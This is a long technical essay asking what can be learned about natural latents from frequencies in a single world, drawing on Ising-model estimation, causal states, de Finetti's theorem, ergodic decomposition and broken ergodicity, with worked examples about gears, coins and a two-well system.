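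So counts alone cannot supply the joint distribution of large parts. This is a problem for natural latents because redundancy usually improves as the parts grow, for example from single gas molecules to large chunks of gas. We can still count coarse summaries of large parts, such as the average direction of each square to one decimal place, but we have to choose the summaries first.

### Fitting a model to one configuration

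Another way to get beyond short blocks is to assume a form for the distribution and use the counts to fix its unknown numbers. Statisticians have worked out how far this can go for the Ising model. A configuration of N magnets, with values σᵢ of +1 or −1, has probability proportional to

exp(β Σ Jᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ),

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between magnets i and j, the sum runs over all pairs, and β sets the overall strength. Suppose that Jᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on a square grid and 0 otherwise. A magnet with three neighbours up and one down then points up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4β)).

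If we examine every magnet with three neighbours up and one down in one large configuration, and find that 80 per cent of them point up, β must be about 0.35. The model then predicts that 94 per cent of the magnets with all four neighbours up will also point up. We can check this in the same configuration, because it contains many examples of each five-magnet pattern. Once we have β, the model assigns a probability to every configuration of the million-magnet grid.

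Going from five magnets to a million assumes that each magnet depends on the rest only through its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. Counts can refute this assumption, for instance if magnets with four neighbours up are themselves up 85 per cent of the time instead of 94. But counts of short patterns can't prove it, because they could miss a weak influence over long distances.

Julian Besag's *pseudolikelihood* method generalises this. It takes the probability of each magnet's direction given the others, and chooses the β that maximises the product of these probabilities. This avoids computing the constant that makes the probabilities of all 2^N configurations add up to 1, which is usually infeasible for large N.

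Chatterjee (2007) proved in *Estimation in Spin Glasses* that one configuration is often enough. If the couplings are known, the error of the pseudolikelihood estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it would for N independent observations. His theorem requires the couplings to stay bounded as N grows and the interactions to have an effect proportional to the system's size. It covers systems whose correlations nobody can calculate, including the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of magnets has its own random coupling. It also holds at critical temperatures, where simple averages converge slowly.

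Chatterjee also gave an example in which the method fails. In the Curie–Weiss model, every magnet interacts with every other with the same strength, 1/N. If β is below 1, about half the magnets point up, so their influences cancel and each magnet behaves almost like a fair coin. The estimate then approaches 1 whatever the true β is. If β is above 1, most magnets point the same way, and we can estimate β from the size of the majority. The average direction m satisfies m = tanh(βm), so if the majority is 93 per cent, m is 0.86 and β is about 1.5.

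*Inference in Ising Models* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2015) explains the difference using the log-partition function, the logarithm of the normalising constant, defined so that it is zero when the magnets are independent. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between N fair coins and the Ising distribution, which is the average evidence against the interaction that a configuration of fair coins would provide. If it grows in proportion to some number a, the error in estimating β shrinks in proportion to 1/√a. If it stays bounded as the system grows, no method can recover β, because even a very large configuration contains only limited evidence about it.

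Suppose N = 1,000,000 people each have d contacts, and each contact's influence is proportional to 1/d, so the total influence on each person is the same. If β is below 1, the error in estimating it from one configuration is on the order of √(d/N). This is about 0.01 with 100 contacts and 0.1 with 10,000. When everyone is in contact with everyone else, the error is about 1, which makes the estimate useless. If β is above 1, the error is about 0.001 for any number of contacts. On lattices and other networks where the number of contacts stays bounded, one configuration is enough to estimate β on both sides of the threshold.

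Mukherjee, Bhowal and colleagues (2026), in *Ising Models on Inhomogeneous Random Graphs*, studied large random networks below the threshold, where the estimation error is on the order of the square root of the density of links. If one in a hundred possible links exists, the error is about 0.1, and adding members at the same density doesn't reduce it. For sparse networks, they derived a simple formula for the estimate, with a valid confidence interval, and proved that no other method does better in large networks. For dense networks, they showed that consistent estimation is impossible. The standard maximum-likelihood estimate is then infinite with a probability that doesn't vanish as the network grows.

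The problem is harder if an outside field of unknown strength also pushes every magnet in one direction. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (2018) shows that one configuration is still enough to estimate both unknowns consistently when each magnet has a bounded number of neighbours, but not on a dense random network.

If the couplings are also unknown, one configuration can't determine an arbitrary table of them. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Ising models from one or multiple samples* that a configuration of n magnets contains n bits, whereas the table has on the order of n² entries. One configuration can determine a table from a restricted family, with an error that depends on the family's size. If the table is a weighted sum of k known patterns, the total error is about √k, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows exponentially with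 the largest total influence on any one magnet. For instance, a grid might have one unknown strength for all horizontal links and another for all vertical ones, so k is 2. The total error is then small and spread over two million links, so each strength is accurate to within a few thousandths, constants aside.

Dagan and colleagues also observe that several independent samples of a small system are equivalent to one sample of a large system made of disconnected copies. Repeated experiments help because every copy has the same couplings. Spatial averages rely on a similar assumption, that distant regions of one grid obey the same rule and so can serve as copies. As an example of a case without repetition, Dagan and colleagues describe a social network whose members use either Android phones or iPhones. Looking again the next day would show almost the same choices, so it would not count as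 a fresh sample.

When a model forbids some configurations, the amount a single sample reveals can change abruptly. *Learning Hard-Constrained Models with One Sample* (2023) studies colourings of networks in which neighbours must have different colours. It finds that learning from one sample switches from efficient to impossible, depending on the number of colours and links. To see how learning can become impossible, suppose people stand in groups of four, each wearing one of four colours, and no two members of a group may match. Every group then has exactly one person in red, whether people like red or hate it, so no sample of any size reveals the strength of the preference. Such restrictions don't always prevent learning. *Learning the Inverse Temperature of Ising Models under Hard Constraints* (2025) cites earlier work that succeeded with one sample of the hard-core model, in which no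 two neighbouring sites may both be occupied.

A fitted model also gives probabilities to configurations that the sample doesn't contain. If the magnets on a grid interact strongly and most of them point up, the fitted Ising model gives equal probability to most of them pointing down. Because either direction is possible under the model, the common direction is informative, as a natural latent over distant regions has to be. But the equal probabilities come from the model's symmetry, not from frequencies in the sample.

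### One very large simulation

Particle physicists have tested the idea that one large sample can replace many. They simulate quarks and gluons on a four-dimensional spacetime lattice, and normally they generate many configurations of moderate size and average over them. In 2017, Martin Lüscher proposed generating a single configuration, or a few, on a very large lattice and averaging over positions within it. He called such a configuration a *master field*.

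The method relies on fields in distant regions fluctuating almost independently. The error of an average over positions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the lattice's volume. Physicists can estimate that error from the same configuration by measuring how a quantity at one place correlates with the same quantity at others and putting the results into the variance formula. If correlations decay exponentially with correlation length ξ, the sum in the formula is 12π²ξ⁴ in four dimensions. A lattice 20 correlation lengths wide in each direction is then worth about 1,350 independent samples.

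Lüscher had a practical reason for wanting this. On fine lattices, the usual algorithms hardly ever change a global quantity called the topological charge, so a long run may produce many configurations with the same charge. This matters much less on a very large lattice, because the charge in each region still varies and the effect of a fixed total on local averages shrinks as the volume grows.

Master fields are good evidence that averages over space can stand in for averages over many worlds, but the physicists who generate them know the law that defines the distribution and run the algorithm until its output is typical of that law. They build the uniformity that the method needs into the program, whereas someone studying the actual universe has to infer it.

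### Grouping pasts by the futures that follow

Causal states, which group past records by the futures they predict, require less knowledge of the distribution. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that, for a sequence in time, causal states are smaller than any other summary that predicts equally well.

Treating the whole configuration of a spatial system as one record runs into the block-length limit. Shalizi (2003) notes in *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* that no configuration of a large network ever repeats in a data set of reasonable size. Predicting each site from its own history alone would be feasible but would miss the influence of the other sites. Shalizi instead uses the fact that influences travel at a limited speed. The *past light cone* of a site at a given moment contains the site itself and every earlier site and moment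 that could have influenced it. The *future light cone* contains everything it could influence later. Two past cones belong to the same *local causal state* if they give the same probabilities for the future cone.

Suppose each cell in a row is on or off, and at every step it copies its left neighbour's previous value with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. If we know only that influence travels at most one cell per step, a past cone that goes back two steps contains 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 cells, so there are 512 possible pasts. Of those nine values, only the present value of the cell at the cone's tip helps to predict the future cone. The 512 pasts therefore fall into two local causal states, one for "on" and one for "off".

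Shalizi's algorithm can find these two states without knowing the copying rule:

1. List every past cone that occurs in the data, up to some depth, and count how often each future cone follows it.
2. Take the pasts in random order and put the first one in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later past with the existing groups, using a statistical test such as chi-squared, and add it to the first group whose futures don't differ significantly from its own.
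4. If every group differs significantly, start a new one.

Observing 20,000 cells for 200 steps gives about four million cones to count. The most common of the 512 pasts would each occur about 80,000 times, and the rarest only about a dozen times. Grouping pasts pools the statistics of the rare ones with those of the common ones.

Shalizi proves that, given enough data, the algorithm converges on the correct local causal states. The user must know the network's links, the maximum speed of influence, and how deep the cones have to be. He also proves that a site's past and future cones are independent given its local causal state, and that the states of all the sites at one moment are enough to predict the whole network's future as well as possible. Local counts can therefore yield a global predictor, while counts of whole configurations cannot.

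The data can come from many copies of a network or, if the network is ergodic, from one copy observed over time. On an irregular network, light cones at different sites have different shapes, so we need a long history of each site. On a regular grid, the cones all have the same shape, so we can pool data from every site and moment if the statistics are the same throughout.

Rupe and Crutchfield (2020), in *Spacetime Autoencoders Using Local Causal States*, estimated local causal states from a single simulation of 20,000 sites, each holding a number between 0 and 1. They discarded the first 300 steps and used the next 200. Since exact values would make every cone unique, they first clustered similar cones, giving less weight to cells further away in time. They counted which clusters of futures followed which clusters of pasts, and merged pasts with approximately the same futures into one state.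 They then counted how often each state followed each combination of neighbouring states one step earlier, and used these counts to forecast the next 100 steps. When a forecast reached a combination that had never occurred, they drew a state at random according to the current frequencies across the row of sites. They describe the results as preliminary.

Their system isn't stationary. The boundaries between regions of vertical and horizontal stripes drift and annihilate in pairs when they meet, so they become rarer over time. Shalizi and Moore note that causal states don't need full stationarity, only that a given past always gives the same probabilities for the future, even if some pasts become more common. Mediation then holds for any mixture of pasts, but the redundancy error depends on the mixture. For light cones, even this weaker condition may hold only approximately, because a boundary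 can enter the future cone from outside the past cone, and this happens less often as boundaries die out.

Loomis and Crutchfield show that, for any stationary and ergodic process in discrete time, predictions from longer and longer pasts converge for almost every history, and that samples can approximate the resulting states. Finding a short list of states is harder. Suppose a lamp occasionally switches on or off, and we learn its state over a telephone line that sometimes garbles the message. Every earlier message then slightly shifts the probability that the lamp is on, so different histories generally give slightly different predictions.

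In *Picking Up the Pieces*, Henter and Kleijn (2013) proved that random errors of this kind can turn a process with two causal states into one with infinitely many. An algorithm that looks for exact matches finds more and more states as it considers longer histories. They recovered the original structure by allowing approximate matches, much as the clerk rounded the widths of the gears' teeth.

### The link to natural latents

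A contributor to the discussion of Wentworth's work has suggested that natural latents generalise causal states. The connection is easy to prove for two parts, X₁ and X₂, that have an exact natural latent. By mediation, values of X₁ with the same latent value give the same probabilities for X₂. Values of X₁ with different latent values allow no values of X₂ in common, because X₂ also reveals the latent. So if we group the values of X₁ by the probabilities they give for X₂, each group corresponds to exactly one value of the latent.

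The clerk can therefore find the moulds without first guessing that they exist. She treats the left half of each gear as the past and the right half as the future, and runs Shalizi's algorithm on her rough table. Among the gears from mould B, 640 of the 1,250 with a burr on the left also have one on the right, compared with 615 of the 1,250 without. The chi-squared statistic is 1.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level, so the algorithm merges the two records. If the other moulds behave similarly, she ends up with four groups, one for each mould. In her fine table, where every record occurs once, no difference could be significant, and the algorithm would put all the gears in one group.

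Where no exact natural latent exists, the groups still mediate but may not be redundant. The row of copying cells has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, the same as the lamp in the last section. In a generic distribution, each value of X₁ gives a slightly different distribution over X₂, so each value is its own group and the grouping does not summarise X₁.

Shalizi also conjectured that local causal states form a *Markov field*, in which each state depends on the rest only through its neighbours in space and time. He reports that this held in every discrete lattice system checked, but he had no proof. If the conjecture is true, the joint distribution of the states has the same general form as an Ising model, with a separate term for each small group of neighbours. The same contributor thought this might connect natural latents to the Gibbs distributions of statistical physics.

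Wentworth has used light cones differently. Take a network of variables and repeatedly redraw each one at random given its neighbours, starting from a configuration typical of the distribution. After T rounds, regions at least 2T links apart are independent given the starting configuration, because nothing else could have influenced both. The starting configuration therefore mediates between distant regions, but it contains much that no single region reveals, and Wentworth hopes to compress it into something closer to a natural latent. Redrawing requires the probability of each variable given its neighbours. On a uniform grid with short-range influences, counts of small patches in one large configuration can supply those probabilities.

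## What can one world not show, because it never varies there?

All 10,000 gears in a warehouse are steel. Suppose a visitor knows that foundries use either steel or brass, and thinks the two equally likely. She can weigh the left half of one gear and learn what the right half is made of. Under her probabilities, the halves share one bit about the alloy, and the alloy is a natural latent over them. A clerk who counts the gears by alloy finds no brass, so in his table the alloy has zero entropy and the halves share no information about it.

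The mould is an instance-level latent because it differs from gear to gear. The alloy is a *shared latent* because it has one value for all the instances in the world. We can find that value by counting, but natural latents also need weighted alternatives to it, and the count contains none. The same problem affects Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, since the bias of Carol's coin has one value for every flip she makes.

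### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence of observations is *exchangeable* if reordering it never changes its probability. Independent flips of one coin are exchangeable, but so are some sequences that are not independent. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a page from Shalizi's online notebook, gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased 75 per cent towards heads or 75 per cent towards tails. Before any flips are seen, each has a 50 per cent chance of heads, but the flips are not independent, because each is evidence of the coin's bias. After h heads in n flips, the odds that the coin is biased towards heads are 3^(2h−n) to 1. Six heads in ten flips make the odds 9 to 1, and the chance that the next flip lands heads rises to 70 per cent.

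The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities are degrees of belief, proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the probabilities we would get by picking a distribution at random and then drawing every observation independently from it.

The theorem implies that if we split an infinite exchangeable sequence into two infinite parts, the distribution behind it is an exact natural latent over them. It satisfies mediation because the observations are independent given the distribution, and redundancy because the long-run frequencies in either part reveal the distribution. So anyone who judges that the order of the observations doesn't matter is committed to that latent, whether or not they believe in a hidden coin.

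De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. If we shuffle one red card and one black card and turn them over one at a time, the result is exchangeable, but the colours never match, whereas two flips of any coin, however biased, match at least half the time. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, proved that the theorem still holds approximately when the draws are a small part of a large stock. If each observation has c possible values and we take k observations out of n, the probability of any event differs by at most 2ck/n from its value under the closest mixture of independent draws. For ten gears out of 10,000, with four possible moulds, that is 2 × 4 × 10/10,000, or 0.008. The proof works because drawing a few gears from a large stock is nearly the same whether or not we put each one back. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (2024) gives bounds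 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that defines the mediation error. These bounds don't depend on how many values an observation can take, so they would apply even to the clerk's most detailed records.

In the finite version, the latent is the make-up of the whole stock, such as 2,500 gears from each of four moulds. Given the make-up, small samples are nearly independent, and any large sample reveals it. The shares used as probabilities for the moulds are therefore themselves the value of a shared latent, and the warehouse has only one such value.

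### What one history leaves out

The order of events in time usually matters, so exchangeability is too strong an assumption for most histories. John von Neumann's ergodic decomposition needs only a stationary measure, which it expresses as a mixture of ergodic measures, called its ergodic components. De Finetti's mixture of independent sequences is a special case. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014) explain in *Learning the ergodic decomposition* that an observer can reconstruct the true component from a single typical infinite history. Valadier points out in *What Differentiates Stationary Stochastic Processes from Ergodic Ones* that one can identify the law of the whole process from one history only if the process is ergodic.

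Suppose someone draws a coin from the earlier bag, which held a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. If half the tosses are heads, they learn that they drew the fair coin, but not what else was in the bag. The tosses would look the same if the bag had held 999,999 biased coins and one fair one, or only fair coins. Shalizi and Kontorovich (2013), in *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*, conclude that it is exceedingly hard, if not impossible, to learn anything about averages over such a mixture from a single history, however long.

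The missing weights determine how strongly the past and future depend on each other. Shalizi and Kontorovich consider one process that produces only zeros and another that produces only ones. Within either process, the past carries no information about the future, because nothing varies. In a mixture of the two, any one symbol determines all the others. To measure the dependence, they take each possible past, find the distant future event whose probability changes most when that past is known, and average the size of that change over pasts. If the components have weights πᵢ, the result is Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). It equals 0.5 for equal weights, about 0.02 for weights of 99 and 1 per cent, and 0 if one process is certain. Someone who sees only zeros cannot tell which of these cases they are in.

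Measuring how unpredictable the symbols are doesn't help either. In *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, Crutchfield (2025) gives an upper bound on the entropy of a block of symbols from a mixture. The bound is the average entropy of such a block under the components, plus the entropy of the weights. If the mixture has a million equally likely components, the weights have an entropy of about 20 bits. They can add at most that much to a block of any length, so their contribution per symbol goes to zero as the block grows.

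### How much two batches of flips share

Carol's even prior over the bias makes every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 equally likely in a batch. Seeing one batch then leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other, a figure Wentworth and Lorell explain with a rough check. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 6 per cent, and uncertainty between two outcomes is at most one bit, so the average uncertainty should be no more than about 0.06 bits.

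Their theorem then implies that, given the exact bias, the uncertainty about the median is at most 0.12 bits. They leave lowering this limit to 0.058 as an exercise, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04. So in this example the median is nearly a function of the bias, as the theory predicts.

The median is only a small part of what the batches have in common. To find the total, start with the probability of a particular sequence of n flips with d heads, which is 1/((n+1) × C(n,d)), where C(n,d) is the number of ways to place d heads among n flips. The entropy of the sequence is

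S(n) = log₂(n+1) + the average of log₂ C(n,d) over d = 0, 1, …, n.

Two batches of n flips make up one sequence of 2n flips, so the information they share is 2S(n) − S(2n). For n = 1,000, S(n) is 725.73 bits and S(2n) is 1,447.58 bits, so the batches share 3.88 bits. The median accounts for only 0.94 bits of this. Given the median, the batches still share 2.94 bits, so the median is redundant but a poor mediator.

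| Flips in each batch | Information the batches share (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.9 |

For large batches, the figure is close to ½ log₂ n − 1.1 bits. The error in estimating the bias from n flips is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many flips halve the error. This doubles the number of biases Carol can tell apart and adds one bit.

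### The same coin with its actual bias

Suppose the coin on Carol's table has a fixed bias of 0.7. Each batch of 1,000 flips then contains about 700 heads, give or take 14 or so. The flips are independent, so whether the first batch has more or fewer than 700 heads has no bearing on the second, and two batches of any size share no information. If Carol made two million flips and cut the record into 1,000 pairs of batches, she would find no relationship within the pairs, apart from small accidental correlations. The median flip would be heads in every batch.

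Only a trivial latent still satisfies both conditions. When the parts are already independent, a constant latent counts as a mediator. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any redundant latent is a function of that mediator, so it is constant too. The bias, fixed at 0.7, satisfies both conditions, but so does any other constant.

Carol's probabilities approach this result as she learns. After a million flips with 700,000 heads, she expects the next flip to land heads with probability 0.70, as does anyone else who started with a reasonably smooth prior. The next two batches of 1,000 flips then have less than a millionth of a bit of mutual information under her probabilities. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove more generally that, for stationary processes, a Bayesian's short-term predictions come close to those of someone who knew the component from the start, except in rare periods.

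This makes it hard for counting to replace the assumption of Agreement on Observables. Observers who watch one coin for long enough come to agree about future flips, but the distribution they agree on has no spread in the bias, so the bias is no longer an informative latent. The 3.9 bits depend on Carol's probabilities before she looked, and nothing in one world requires two observers to share those.

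The figure of 0.058 also depends on the prior, mainly on how much weight the prior gives to biases near one half. The table shows how the figure changes with the prior for batches of 1,000 flips.

| Prior over the bias | Information the batches share (bits) | Uncertainty left about the median (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 3.9 | 0.058 |
| Even from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Even from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1 | 3.7 | Practically 0 |
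| Bell curve around 0.5, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.7 | 0 | 0, since the median never varies |

A coin that settles at 70 per cent heads rules out any prior that gives no weight to biases near 0.7. Two of the spread-out priors remain, the one that is even from 0 to 1 and the one that leaves out the middle. The second has a density of 1.25 at 0.7, against 1 for the first, so a long run of flips favours it by odds of 1.25 to 1. More flips will never change those odds, because the two priors differ only in the weight they give to coins that Carol doesn't have.

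### Pólya's urn

Frequencies within one world cannot establish even that there is a hidden bias, because the same statistics can arise without one. An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this for ever. The probability of drawing white, white and black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For black, white and white it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Carol, with her even prior, also gives 1/12 to any sequence of two heads and one tail.

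The draws are exchangeable, and sequences of every length have the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias someone picked uniformly from 0 to 1. The share of white balls settles to a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and given the limit, the draws are independent. But no coin produces the draws, and nothing fixes the limit in advance. The early draws largely determine it. If the first draw is white, the share of white balls jumps from one half to two thirds, while the thousandth draw changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

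*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a similar pair of models, in which Alice explains a run of numbers by the bias of a die and Bob uses a complicated neural network that makes the same predictions. Here Bob can use the urn, whose contents after 1,000 draws, say 701 white balls and 301 black, mediate between those draws and the next thousand. The contents also give Alice's bias to within about 0.03, so the two models approximately translate into each other, as the uniqueness of natural latents requires.

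Changing the balls in the urn after three draws would change its long-run share, whereas a coin has no contents to change. But no tally of results could distinguish the two, even with thousands of urns and thousands of coins with evenly spread biases. So when a single world shows a constant share of 70 per cent, that share may be the value of something set beforehand or the result of chance events along the way, and the frequencies are the same in either case. The theory of natural latents doesn't depend on which is true, because its conditions concern only the joint distribution, but it does need the distribution over other possible shares.

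### When the rule changes within one record

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby study *predictive information*, the information that a sequence's past carries about its future. They write the entropy of a block of N symbols as S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N), where S₀ is the entropy rate and S₁ grows more slowly than N. Predictive information is the entropy of the past plus the entropy of the future, minus the entropy of both together, so the terms proportional to N cancel. S₁(N) is therefore the information that N symbols carry about an infinite future. For Carol's 1,000 flips it is about 4.4 bits, 3.9 of which are information about the next 1,000 flips.

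If a model's K parameters take random values at the start of a stream and then stay fixed, S₁ usually grows as (K/2) log₂ N. Carol's coin has one parameter, its bias, so K = 1 and the formula matches the half-logarithm in the calculation for her coin.

Bialek and colleagues tested the idea by simulating chains of a billion tiny magnets, like those of the Ising model, and counting how often every short pattern occurred. In one chain, the coupling between neighbouring magnets was the same throughout, and S₁ stayed constant as the patterns got longer. In another, the simulation redrew the coupling at random every 400,000 magnets, and S₁ grew logarithmically. In a third, the simulation also reset long-range couplings, and S₁ grew faster, as a power of N.

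The experiment cleanly separates shared latents from instance-level ones. An observer who didn't know the constant chain's coupling would learn it by watching, but the pattern counts don't measure that learning, because every pattern comes from the same coupling. The chain with changing couplings contains 2,500 of them, so its counts include the variation. Bialek and colleagues note that predictive information is, strictly, a property of an ensemble of data.

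Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, find the source of the growth by splitting the information that past and future share into the part they share when the parameters are known and the part they share only because the parameters are unknown. For a coin with a random bias, the first part is zero, so all the shared information comes from the bias, which is chosen once and then stays fixed. With K parameters, the second part grows as (K/2) log(MN/(M+N)) for M flips followed by N more.

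They dispute that this growth is a universal signature of learning. In some ergodic processes, such as a system at the onset of chaos, shared information also grows logarithmically, though there is no hidden parameter to learn. So logarithmic growth in the counts from one record is not enough to show that the rule varies within that record.

### Pooling many coins

The obvious reply is to find more coins. If a mint had struck 10,000 coins with evenly spread biases, the bias would be an instance-level latent, like the mould of a gear. A table with one pair of batches from each coin, with the head counts sensibly rounded, would then reproduce most of Carol's 3.9 bits from frequencies alone.

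This works, but each coin needs enough flips. *Ultimate limit on learning non-Markovian behavior* (2023) discusses samples that each come from one of several processes. It notes that when the processes can produce the same sequences, learning how often each process occurs and learning the processes themselves depend on each other. Two biased coins are its simplest case. Suppose half the coins in a box land heads 40 per cent of the time and half 60 per cent. If we flip each coin once, we get 50 per cent heads, just as we would with fair coins. If we flip each coin twice, the two flips match 52 per cent of the time instead of 50, and we need about 2,500 coins for that difference to be twice the typical chance error. With 1,000 flips per coin, ten coins will almost certainly show that there are two kinds.

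Once the bias has a frequency, though, the mint's spread of biases becomes a new shared latent. Any 5,000 coins reveal it, so an observer who was unsure how the mint worked would learn a good deal about one half of the stock from the other half. But there is one mint, with one spread, so a count of its coins gives that spread an entropy of zero. We could pool a hundred mints, but then their spreads would be instances of something more general, such as the standards of the minting trade, which would be the new shared latent. Each step up leaves fewer instances to count and requires a decision about which mints or trades belong together, which is the reference class problem again.

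We can use the lower levels of the regress without completing it. For example, a coin's bias can be an approximate natural latent in a table of 10,000 coins even though the mint's spread is not a latent in that table. But pooling can't help with a quantity that has the same value in everything we could pool. The electron's charge appears to be such a quantity, since physicists have found the same value everywhere they have looked.

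### Conditions for each value separately

The other reply is that the theory may not need weights at all. Mediation is an equation that can be checked separately for each value of the latent. The batches are independent given a bias of 0.2, 0.55 or 0.7, however likely each bias is. Redundancy does involve an average over the latent, because it is a conditional entropy, but we can replace it with a condition on each value. We can require a rule that estimates the latent from any one part and is very likely to be close to the true value, whatever that value is.

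Carol's coin meets this demand. By Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws, the share of heads in 1,000 flips has at least a 98.6 per cent chance of lying within 0.05 of the coin's bias. This holds for every bias from 0 to 1, so the calculation needs no prior. Shalizi and Kontorovich use the same idea in learning theory, where they show that a guarantee that holds for each component of a mixture also holds for the mixture, without extra data. They justify this by arguing that a learner should care about the future of the history she is in, not about an average over "some hypothetical prior distribution of inaccessible alternative dynamical systems".

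This preserves a good part of the theory. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a coin's bias is either at most 0.4 or at least 0.6, and on nothing else about it. For every such bias, the chance that the median of a batch of 1,000 flips falls on the wrong side is below two in a billion. So under any prior on this family, either of two such batches leaves less than a ten-millionth of a bit of uncertainty about which side the bias is on. Whatever weights Bob gives these biases, anything in his model that mediates between the batches must therefore determine the side almost exactly. This weakens Agreement on Observables, because Alice and Bob no longer have to assign the same probabilities to what they will see.

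Some distinctions cannot be drawn from one world. If biases arbitrarily close to one half are allowed, then for a coin with a bias of exactly one half, the median of Carol's flips is as likely to be heads as tails, however many times she flips it. Only a prior can make such coins rare enough to ignore.

The larger problem is that Alice and Bob must share a family of possible values, nearly all of them unrealised. If the family contains only the actual bias, the conditions hold and the latent is trivial. Al-Najjar and Shmaya note that a distribution can be divided into components in infinitely many ways, and describe two extremes. The first treats the whole mixture as a single component. For Carol's coin this leaves all 3.9 bits unexplained, so mediation fails. The second treats every complete sequence of flips as a separate component. Mediation then holds exactly, but nobody can recover the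 component from one batch, and learning it from the flips so far doesn't help to predict the next one. The ergodic decomposition, the finest division into stationary components, avoids both extremes. But it starts from a measure over histories, and the measure we read off one ergodic history has only one component.

The actual value also doesn't determine which family it belongs to. Carol's coin, with its independent flips and 70 per cent heads, belongs to a family of coins that differ in bias. It also belongs to a family of coins that all land heads 70 per cent of the time but differ in how strongly each flip tends to repeat the last. The actual coin is the member of that family whose tendency is zero. The strength of this tendency is as good a latent as the bias, because a batch of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate it fairly well, and batches separated by a gap are nearly independent given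 its value. Every flip of the actual coin is consistent with both families, so its frequencies can't determine whether its abstraction is the bias or the tendency to repeat.

Other coins in her own world give Carol grounds for choosing the family of biases. People have changed how often coins land heads by bending them, and few have seen a coin whose flips depend on the previous one. This is pooling again, and it works as long as something in the world varies in the relevant way. If a quantity doesn't vary anywhere in the world, the family has to come from a theory about what could have been different.

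## What happens when a system does not explore all its possible states?

The laws of physics would allow the atoms of a steel gear to rearrange themselves into a ball. Heat constantly jostles the atoms, but a gear on a shelf keeps its teeth because the change would take far longer than the age of the universe. The alloy in the last section had one value throughout the warehouse, whereas a gear's shape could change through the motion of its own atoms but doesn't in any period we can observe.

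Physicists call this *broken ergodicity*. Richard Palmer's *Broken ergodicity* (1982) set out the general theory. A system with broken ergodicity stays within one region of its possible states, called a *component*, throughout the observation. Palmer proposed averaging over each component separately, then weighting the components by the probability that the system ends up in each. A history confined to one component can supply that component's average but not the weights, just as tossing one coin from the bag didn't show what else was in it.

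*A New Look at Broken Ergodicity* (Stein and Newman, 1994) explains how Palmer defined a component. We choose a timescale and a probability, such as 1,000 seconds and 0.99. A region is a component if a system that starts inside it has more than the chosen probability of staying there for that long, and visits a representative sample of the region's states in that time. Palmer's components therefore depend on the chosen timescale, unlike those of the ergodic decomposition, which a system never leaves.

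Energy barriers are the main reason a system stays confined to some of its possible states. The average time a system takes to cross a barrier by random thermal motion grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Suppose a group of atoms attempts a crossing 10¹³ times a second, a typical rate of atomic vibration. A barrier 30 times the typical thermal energy then holds for about a second, one 50 times that energy for about 16 years, and one 70 times that energy for about 8 billion years. So a finite barrier can break ergodicity for practical purposes, even if it isn't very high.

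### A system with two wells

Suppose a system has two wells, left and right, with ten positions in each. At every step it jumps to a random position in its current well, except that one time in a million it jumps to a random position in the other well. It is equally likely to start in either well.

Let the parts be its position now and its position 1,000 steps later, and let the latent be the well it is in now. Mediation holds exactly, because the present position affects the later one only through the well. Redundancy very nearly holds. The present position reveals the well with certainty, and the later position gives the wrong answer one time in 1,000. The uncertainty that remains is

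0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

The well is therefore a good natural latent over moments 1,000 steps apart. The table shows what happens as the interval grows.

| Steps between the two moments | Chance of being in the other well | Redundancy error (bits) | Average share of the interval spent in the starting well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 99.95% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.080 | 99.5% |
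| 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.44 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 43% | 0.99 | 72% |
| 10,000,000 | 50% | 1.00 | 52.5% |

Now suppose we have only one history of 1,000 steps. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the system stays in one well and visits each of that well's ten positions about 100 times. Its time average therefore describes that well accurately but gives the other well no weight. The label has one value throughout, so its entropy is zero, as it was for the alloy.

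A history of ten million steps contains about ten switches, so its average covers both wells, though not very accurately. The share of time spent in the left well is typically 15 percentage points away from one half, and getting within one point takes about 2.5 billion steps. But in the ten-million-step history, the label no longer connects the start with the end, because knowing the first well doesn't help predict the last.

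One of these problems concerns the length of the record, and the other concerns the interval between the moments we compare. If we tabulated pairs of moments 1,000 steps apart in a record of ten billion steps, with about 10,000 switches, both labels would occur about equally often, and the redundancy error would again be about 0.011 bits. So a single history can supply the distribution behind a lasting abstraction, but only if it runs many times as long as the abstraction lasts.

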